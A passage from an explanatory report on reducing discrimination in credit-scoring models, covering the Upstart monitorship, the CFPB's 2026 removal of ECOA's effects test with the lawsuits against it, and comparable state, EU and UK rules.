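where λ sets how much accuracy the lender will give up for a smaller disparity. The lender trains models with several values of λ and compares the results. In adversarial debiasing, a second model analyses the disparities in the first model's results and sends back feedback, which the first model uses to reduce them. An engineer who had used adversarial methods at a lender told Black and colleagues that they were far more effective than drop-one analysis. Many lenders still avoid such methods because they fear that using demographic data in training would count as disparate treatment.

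A penalty on disparity can also produce a model that ranks safer applicants below riskier ones. In the worked example, the cheapest race-blind way to shrink the approval gap is to reject people in the highest band, because 600 of its 700 members belong to group B. This costs 10.5G for each percentage point, while approving people in the third band costs 25G. A lender that uses such a penalty therefore also needs a rule that safer applicants never rank below riskier ones.

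### Searching for the best possible linear model

Gillis and colleagues take a more exhaustive approach for linear models, such as logistic regression. Their method works as follows:

1. Measure the false negative and false positive rates of the lender's existing model.
2. Require any alternative to do at least as well on both.
3. Choose a measure of disparity, such as the largest gap between groups' false negative rates.
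4. Search all linear models that meet the requirements for the one with the smallest disparity.

The result is either a better model or proof that no linear model using the same data is less discriminatory. Ordinary penalised training cannot provide that proof, because it usually replaces the true error and disparity with approximations that are easier to minimise.

Step 2 limits both error rates because two equally accurate models can earn very different profits. The existing model in the worked example wrongly rejects 270 people and wrongly approves 95. An alternative that wrongly rejected 50 fewer people and wrongly approved 50 more would be just as accurate but earn 150G less.

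The requirement can reject a more profitable model. The model with rent records earns 100G more than the existing model, but it would fail because it approves 115 people who default instead of 95. The method also requires data on who would have repaid, so a lender that has data only on past borrowers faces the selective labels problem again.

Gillis and colleagues applied the method to real consumer finance datasets and found less discriminatory models across the prediction tasks. They aimed to produce a single model that a lender could use, whereas the method that Coston and colleagues applied to the Australian loans can pick a model at random for each decision. Gillis and colleagues object that a rejected applicant could keep applying under such a system until they got a more favourable model.

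A smaller gap in false negative rates means a smaller gap in true positive rates, so lenders could use the researchers' method to search directly for a model that comes closer to equal opportunity. None of the lenders interviewed reported using that criterion.

### How far can a search go?

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) show in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that good results on existing data do not prove that a model is a real alternative. Someone challenging a lender's model, given the lender's old repayment data and a list of more recent applicants, could propose a rule that approves everyone who repaid in the old data and every recent applicant. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the first dataset and have no disparity on the second, but it would be useless for any other applicant.

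No court would accept this rule, but the same problem can take forms that are harder to detect. A very flexible model can memorise its training data, and a lender that tests many models may pick one whose measured approval gap is small only by chance. Suppose 1,000 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and each measured gap has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The smallest measured gap would be about 6.8 points, but the same model would show a gap of about 10 on new data. When a lender tests every model on the same applicants, the errors are correlated, so the understatement would usually be smaller.

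Developers normally check that a model will work on new applicants by testing it on data they kept aside. Laufer and colleagues point out that a court may have no such data, because both sides may already have used everything available. They conclude that a court must judge whether a proposed model is likely to work on future applicants, partly by asking whether it is much more complicated than the original.

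Base rates also limit how accurate a model with no disparity can be. In the worked example, perfect prediction would leave a gap of 33.5 points, and closing it would require at least 335 wrong decisions among the 2,000 applicants. The existing model already makes 365, so in principle another model could be slightly more accurate and have no gap. The existing disparity is therefore not mathematically necessary, although the lender would need almost perfect information to find such a model. Laufer and colleagues similarly prove that models with smaller disparities exist in most reasonable settings.

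Laufer and colleagues prove that the general problem of searching for a less discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve every case quickly. They argue that this is unlikely to stop a lender in practice, because the lender needs only a better model, not the best one. In their experiments, randomly generated alternatives sometimes reduced disparity on new data, in some cases with no loss of performance.

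### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public account of a lender's search for a less discriminatory model concerns Upstart, an online platform that approves and prices loans for banks and investors. Its machine-learning model uses unconventional data, including where applicants went to college. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that this disadvantaged graduates of historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the finding but reached an agreement with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model.

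Before the tests began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by students' average admission-test scores to grouping them by graduates' average income. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group had the same average as other colleges.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) describes the main tests. The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but its method could not detect proxies formed by combinations of inputs inside the model. Its thresholds for investigating a gap were an adverse impact ratio below 0.90 for approvals and a standardised mean difference above 0.30 for prices. Only the approval gap for Black applicants crossed its threshold.

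The monitor then searched for alternatives by trying many combinations of inputs, adjusting the training settings and retraining the model. It ruled out any alternative that would create a large new disparity for another group, significantly worsen an existing one, or predict another group's risk much less accurately.

The monitor also needed a standard for acceptable performance. Upstart measures the error in its predictions of default and early repayment by dividing its data into parts, training the model on all but one, testing it on the part left out, and repeating this for each part. The average error had a standard error of 10 points on Upstart's scale, which is unpublished. The monitor proposed treating an alternative model's performance as acceptable if its average error was no more than 10 points higher than the existing model's.

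| Compared with Upstart's existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, and at least 0.90 |
| Accepted loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Model 2 met the monitor's standard and predicted defaults about as well as the existing model. Model 4 did not meet the standard, although it would have removed the disparity by the monitor's definition. Upstart would have earned more in fees from either model, but its partners would have borne the expected losses. Relman Colfax treats the loss estimates cautiously because they assume the existing model's predictions are correct.

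A further test suggested that a small loss of accuracy might not last. The monitor trained a simplified version of the existing model and a less discriminatory alternative on older loans. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from the same period, but the difference was only 0.4 points on loans from early 2019. The test was not fully independent, because the monitor had used data from later years, including 2019, to decide which inputs to remove. It also included only people who had received loans.

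### Why Upstart and its monitor disagreed

Upstart replaced its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2 and instead asked Upstart to apply the same method to future models. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations but rejected the monitor's standard for acceptable performance.

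The disagreement is partly about statistics. Suppose a model has errors of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 on five parts of the data. Its average error is 100, with a standard error of about 7. An alternative model with an error 5 points higher on every part averages 105. Under the monitor's approach, the alternative is accurate enough because 105 is within one standard error of 100. Upstart compares the two models on each part and would conclude that the alternative is consistently worse.

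Upstart's comparison is the better way to tell whether one model is less accurate than another, but it does not show whether the difference matters to the business. The monitor's standard is meant to show this, but the result depends on how much data the lender has and how it runs the test. A lender with noisier estimates would have to accept a larger loss of accuracy. When the monitor calculated the range from 15 tests instead of five, the range shrank from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2, at 4.8, only just qualified. A limit on lost profit would be easier to justify, but someone would still have to choose that limit.

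Upstart argued that its business depends on giving investors the most accurate predictions possible. Relman Colfax, the monitor, replied that a lender that accepts no loss of measured accuracy would rarely, if ever, adopt a less discriminatory model, because it built its existing model to maximize that accuracy. Relman Colfax acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart.

Upstart has since developed its own search method based on adversarial debiasing. Because of the operating costs, it planned to use the method on approval disparities only when the adverse impact ratio falls below 0.80, and to keep a more traditional search for ratios between 0.80 and 0.90. Upstart also checks whether its model overestimates default risk for a protected group. This check is closer to a calibration test than anything Black and colleagues heard about. Upstart says in *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*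 that it believes the approach improves fairness while keeping risk estimates accurate. The monitor did not verify the technique.

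## Which rules on unequal lending outcomes are in force at the end of 2026?

A US lender can still be liable for unequal results it did not intend, but since July 2026 this has depended more on the type of loan and the state. The Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact in home loans nationwide. The main federal law for credit cards, car loans, student loans and business loans is ECOA, which the CFPB now reads as banning only disparate treatment. Some state laws cover part of the disparate impact that this reading leaves out. None of the laws compared here requires equal error rates.

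| Law | Position | Rates it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| ECOA, all credit | CFPB removed the effects test from July 21, 2026; two suits challenge this | Neither, on the CFPB's reading |
| Fair Housing Act, home loans | In force | Approval rates and prices, which the lender may justify |
| New Jersey's disparate-impact rule | Took effect in December 2025; mortgage lenders sued in September 2026 | Approval rates, which the lender may justify |
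| State unfair-practices laws | In force | Neither directly, though wrongful rejections could count as harm |
| EU AI Act, credit scoring of individuals | Original start date August 2026; Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 | Accuracy by group, without requiring equality |
| EU data-protection law | In force | Neither |
| EU and UK indirect-discrimination law | In force | Approval rates, which the lender may justify |

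### What the CFPB changed

The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), removed the effects test. The CFPB published it on April 22 and set an effective date of July 21. The rule replaced Regulation B's sentence about what Congress had intended with a statement that ECOA does not provide for an effects test.

The CFPB also deleted commentary warning lenders that someone could use the effects test to challenge neutral factors in a credit scoring system. The new commentary says that such systems generally treat applicants objectively and so avoid disparate treatment, but that disparate treatment could still occur where staff use discretion alongside the score. Age is the only protected characteristic that a scoring system may use.

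A lender can still break the law by deliberately using a neutral factor as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. In the worked example, the 50-point gap in approval rates would not be enough for the CFPB to act. The CFPB would need evidence that the lender chose its cut-off or inputs to disadvantage group A.

The same rule narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying, which now covers only words and images. A lender's choice of where to open branches or advertise no longer counts as discouragement. The CFPB says redlining remains illegal, since a lender still may not reject applicants or offer them worse terms because of race. But approval rates would not show that a lender had avoided group A's neighbourhoods.

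The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged.

### The argument from ECOA's wording

ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and other characteristics. The CFPB argues that these words refer to a lender's reasons, not the results of its decisions.

It relies on how the Supreme Court has read similar laws. The Court's 2015 housing decision relied partly on words that describe a result. The law against age discrimination at work offers a closer comparison, with one clause that bans discriminating against workers because of their age and another that covers actions that "otherwise adversely affect" them. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the justices found disparate impact only in the second clause, which has no counterpart in ECOA.

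The objectors' best reply is that the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act's clause on mortgage lending covers disparate impact, even though that clause, like ECOA, bans discrimination without mentioning results.

The CFPB responds that an exemption near the mortgage clause lets property appraisers consider factors other than race, and that this exemption would be unnecessary if the law covered only intentional discrimination. By contrast, ECOA's exemptions allow practices that could otherwise be disparate treatment, such as asking about marital status for certain purposes or using age in a statistically sound scoring system. They therefore do not imply that Congress had disparate impact in mind.

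Some objectors also argue that Congress must have expected unintentional violations, because ECOA requires courts setting punitive damages to consider how far a violation was intentional. The CFPB replies that this wording may distinguish between degrees of intent, such as deliberate and reckless conduct. A simpler answer is that a lender can accidentally violate ECOA's separate requirement to notify applicants of its decisions.

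On the wording alone, the CFPB has a serious but inconclusive case. The mortgage clause shows that a law can cover disparate impact without mentioning results, so a court would have to decide how much weight to give the appraisers' exemption.

### The argument from history and earlier rulings

The legislative history supports the objectors. The Senate committee that reported on the 1976 amendments wrote that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects" of a lender's practices. The CFPB accepts that a House report provides similar evidence. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the rules at the time, added the effects test to Regulation B in 1977.

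Objectors also cite a 1974 hearing on a draft that defined discrimination as an "invidious" distinction. A witness warned that this word might require proof of intent, and the subcommittee dropped the definition. In 1995 and 1997, Congress rejected bills that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination.

The CFPB gives this evidence little weight because Congress votes on statutes, not committee reports. Supporters of the change add that the 1976 reports came two years after Congress wrote the basic ban. But by the CFPB's own account, Congress re-enacted the whole statute in 1976, which weakens that objection. The rejected bills are poorer evidence than the reports, because legislators may vote down a bill for many reasons.

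Four federal appeals courts have considered whether ECOA covers disparate impact. In 1982, the Ninth Circuit found that it does, in a case about American Express cancelling a widow's card. The Fifth Circuit agreed in 1987, but the Supreme Court vacated that decision on other grounds. The D.C. and Sixth Circuits assumed that it does without deciding the question. The CFPB objects that none of these courts closely analysed ECOA's wording.

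Nine appeals courts had accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act by the time Congress amended it, and the Supreme Court treated this as evidence that Congress approved of them. Fewer courts have ruled on such claims under ECOA, although the CFPB does not cite an appeals court that has rejected them.

It is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The Supreme Court may be more receptive to it now than in 2015, because three of the five justices in the majority in that year's housing case have since left.

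The CFPB also makes the constitutional argument that fear of disparate-impact claims pushes lenders to balance their results by race, which could mean treating similar applicants differently. Objectors reply that the number of loans, unlike the number of university places, is not fixed, so lending to one person need not mean refusing another.

Both sides can find support in the worked example. The lender approves more people in both groups if it buys rent records, but turns away 500 people in group B if it equalises approval rates at the lowest cost. Disparate-impact law has never required equal approval rates, so the second result is more an argument against overreacting to the law than against the law itself.

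### What a regulation can and cannot settle

The CFPB decides how its own staff examine lenders and which cases they bring, but courts have the final say on what ECOA means. Until 2024, courts often deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to find the best reading themselves.

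The CFPB cites *Loper Bright* to explain why it had to correct its earlier reading, but under the same decision judges need not accept its new one. Objectors add that courts should give particular weight to a reading issued soon after Congress passed a law, which would favour the 1977 regulation. One industry group wanted the CFPB to delete the effects test without adding anything in its place, and leave the question to the courts.

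An applicant can therefore still bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA and ask a judge to reject the CFPB's view. The claim probably has the best chance in California and the eight other western states of the Ninth Circuit, where lower courts must follow the appeals court's precedents. The lender could argue, however, that the appeals court did not need to decide the point in 1982.

An applicant who wins that argument may still lose the case. ECOA protects lenders that comply in good faith with an official CFPB rule, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A lender sued over a model it used in late 2026 would probably claim this protection. The applicant could reply that the CFPB only described the law and never told the lender to use that model.

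A future CFPB could also restore the effects test, but it would need another public rulemaking and would have to give reasons for the change. People generally have five years to sue under ECOA, so lenders cannot assume that the current reading will still hold when a lawsuit over a loan made today reaches court.

The CFPB could not delete the effects test for many car dealers, because Congress left the Federal Reserve in charge of ECOA rules for them.

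### Limits on lending with a group in mind

Special-purpose credit programmes were the main lawful way for a private lender to reserve loans for a disadvantaged group. ECOA allows for-profit lenders to offer them "to meet special social needs", on conditions that the CFPB sets.

Under the old conditions, a lender needed a written plan that described the group and the lending standards. It also had to show that, under its usual standards, people in the group probably would not get the credit or would get it on worse terms. It could then require participants to share a characteristic such as race or sex.

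If the lender in the worked example loses ten times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan (L = 10G), it normally lends only to the highest band. It could have opened a programme for the 200 people in group A's second band, 85% of whom would repay. The programme would have had an expected cost of 130G and raised the adverse impact ratio from 0.17 to 0.50. Such a programme is close to a separate cut-off for group A, which the lender could not lawfully use in its ordinary lending.

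The CFPB now bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. The lender could still open the programme to everyone in the second band. That would double the expected cost to 260G. The adverse impact ratio would rise only to 0.375, because half of the loans would go to group B.

For a programme based on another protected characteristic, such as religion, the lender must provide evidence for each borrower that, without the programme, that characteristic would keep the borrower from getting the credit. Few lenders could meet this condition. Objectors said a lender would in effect have to admit that it would otherwise break the law. The CFPB replied that a lender seeking an exception to ECOA's central ban should have to explain why it needs one.

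The agency justifies the new limits by saying that fifty years of anti-discrimination law have changed credit markets. It found no evidence of any market in which, without such programmes, people could not get credit because of their race or sex. That standard is very hard to meet, because the evidence on US mortgages and business loans suggests that some groups are refused more often, not that every lender refuses them.

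The ban on using race or sex does not apply to programmes that federal or state law expressly authorises, or that non-profit organisations run for their members or for economically disadvantaged people. For-profit lenders can design programmes around other facts, such as little credit history. In June 2026 the CFPB withdrew its guidance on offering special-purpose programmes, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026).

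### How federal enforcement had already changed

The CFPB was carrying out the policy in Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025. The order directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and to review pending cases under ECOA, the Fair Housing Act and unfair-practices law. An executive order cannot repeal a statute or stop private lawsuits.

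In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many state-chartered banks, removed the subject from its examination manual in August. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes that the CFPB's rule followed earlier moves to curb fair lending supervision and enforcement.

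These changes may affect lenders' behaviour more than the new wording does, because the lenders Black and colleagues interviewed worried much more about examinations than about private lawsuits.

In January 2026 the federal housing department proposed to delete its own disparate-impact regulation and leave the subject to the courts. This would remove the detailed rules on who must prove what, but it would not undo the Supreme Court's 2015 decision, because the Court was interpreting the statute.

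### The lawsuits against the CFPB

The National Fair Housing Alliance, or NFHA, filed the first suit on May 27, 2026, in federal court in Washington, D.C. The other plaintiffs are Rise Economy, a non-profit group, and two fair lending consultancies, BLDS and SolasAI.

According to the law firm Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the CFPB acted arbitrarily, contradicted ECOA, exceeded its powers and skipped required procedures. They also argue that the rule is invalid because of how the government appointed the agency's acting director, Russell Vought. If they won only on procedure or on the appointment, the court could strike down the rule without deciding whether ECOA covers disparate impact.

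The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed another suit on October 29 in federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that they are challenging all three changes, which cover disparate impact, discouragement and special-purpose programmes. The Legal Defense Fund and the National Consumer Law Center represent them.

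Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the October suit as widening an ongoing legal battle, so the first case had not ended the dispute by then. The CFPB wrote the three changes so that each could stay in force without the others. A court could therefore restore the effects test but leave the limits on special-purpose programmes in place.

### What still binds US lenders

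The Fair Housing Act covers loans to buy, build, repair or improve a home, and other loans secured by one. Mortgage lenders must therefore still be ready to justify unequal approval rates or prices, whatever the CFPB says about ECOA. The Act does not cover an online platform's refusal to make an ordinary personal loan.

The CFPB expects that lenders will spend less on testing models and looking for alternatives, but says the Fair Housing Act and state laws will limit the savings. For the same reason, it expects limited harm to borrowers. It accepts that some may be refused credit or pay more, but did not estimate how many.

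Lenders also asked whether they could keep estimating applicants' race to test their models. The CFPB declined to answer, saying that an answer would be too detailed for a regulation and that it has no authority over the other laws involved. Lenders need these estimates to defend themselves under housing and state law, but the CFPB has warned that changing a policy because of its racial effects may raise constitutional problems.

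On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance covering lending, housing and other areas. According to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026), the attorneys general said that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that they will keep enforcing them.

**New Jersey** has gone further with a detailed rule on disparate impact under its own anti-discrimination law. The rule covers lending, housing and employment, including decisions made by automated tools. As under federal housing law, unequal approval rates are evidence against the lender, but the lender can answer that evidence with a good enough justification.

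The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down the New Jersey rule. It argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The strength of this argument depends on the lender's options. A lender would face a conflict between the rule and federal law if it could reduce a disparity only by setting separate cut-offs by race, but not if it could do so by buying rent records, which help it find people of any race who will repay.

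**Massachusetts** settled with the student lender Earnest for $2.5 million in July 2025. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, and that the company had not tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest agreed to start testing them regularly. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the model was unlawful.

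**Colorado** passed a broad AI law in 2024 that treats lending as a high-risk use. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unlawful disparate impact, but did not set approval or error rates that lenders must meet. In August 2025, legislators delayed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026, to give themselves another session to rewrite it. Lenders' duties have therefore been less settled there than in Massachusetts or New Jersey.

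### Can unfair-practices law take the place of disparate impact?

The Massachusetts case relied partly on the state's consumer protection law, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. Most states have a similar law. Under the federal version, a practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

This test has no step that compares groups. In the worked example, the lender could buy rent records and approve 180 more people who would repay, 135 in group A and 45 in group B. If the records were cheap, an official could argue that refusing to use them harms these people for no good reason. The argument would be just as strong if all 180 belonged to group B.

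Unfairness is therefore more about wrongful rejections than unequal approval rates. It could help group A when a lender uses poor information, which tends to hurt that group most. It would do little about a disparity that remains when the lender uses the best information available. The lender could also say that rejected applicants avoided the harm by borrowing elsewhere, so the official would need evidence that they could not get a similar loan.

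Federal agencies are unlikely to treat discrimination as an unfair practice soon. The CFPB told its examiners to do so in 2022, but a federal judge in Texas ruled the following year that it had exceeded its authority. The 2025 executive order also covers unfairness cases that rely on disparate impact. State attorneys general do not need the CFPB's permission to use their own laws, so they are the more likely source of new cases.

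### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Companies that build these high-risk systems must check their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also document how accurate the systems are, including for particular groups of people where appropriate. Lenders must assess how using the systems could affect people's fundamental rights.

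The Act comes closest of these laws to addressing error rates, because measuring accuracy by group could reveal them. But a lender that reported true positive rates of 56% for one group and 92% for another would not break the Act because of that difference alone. The Act also allows developers, under strict safeguards, to process data on characteristics such as ethnic origin if they cannot otherwise detect and correct bias. US lenders outside the mortgage market usually have to estimate race instead.

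These duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2, 2027, because the technical standards that companies would follow were not ready.

EU data-protection law already gives applicants some rights. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, which declined to explain the score in detail. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The law allows such decisions only in certain cases, and in those cases people can generally ask for human review and contest the result.

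The ruling helps an individual discover and challenge a mistake. It does not require anyone to compare groups, so a credit bureau could give every applicant these rights and still produce very unequal approval rates.

The EU's anti-discrimination directives deal with those rates more directly. They ban neutral practices that put people of one racial or ethnic origin, or of one sex, at a particular disadvantage, unless the practices are appropriate and necessary for achieving a legitimate aim.

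### The United Kingdom

The UK's Equality Act 2010 uses much the same idea, which it calls indirect discrimination. A claimant must show that a lender's practice puts their group, and them personally, at a particular disadvantage. The lender can defend the practice as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as limiting losses from default.

The UK Supreme Court held in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) that claimants do not have to explain why their group does worse. The case concerned a test that civil servants had to pass before promotion. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of White candidates, and nobody knew why. The ruling makes statistical evidence more useful in the UK than in the Fifth Circuit, where a challenger must meet a strict standard for proving what caused a disparity.

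UK lenders also have to do more to justify their practices than US lenders do. In the United States, the challenger usually has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Under the UK's Equality Act, the lender must show that its practice is proportionate, and a court may ask whether the lender could have achieved its aim with less harm. If a court asked this in the worked example, the lender would have to explain why it had not bought the rent records.
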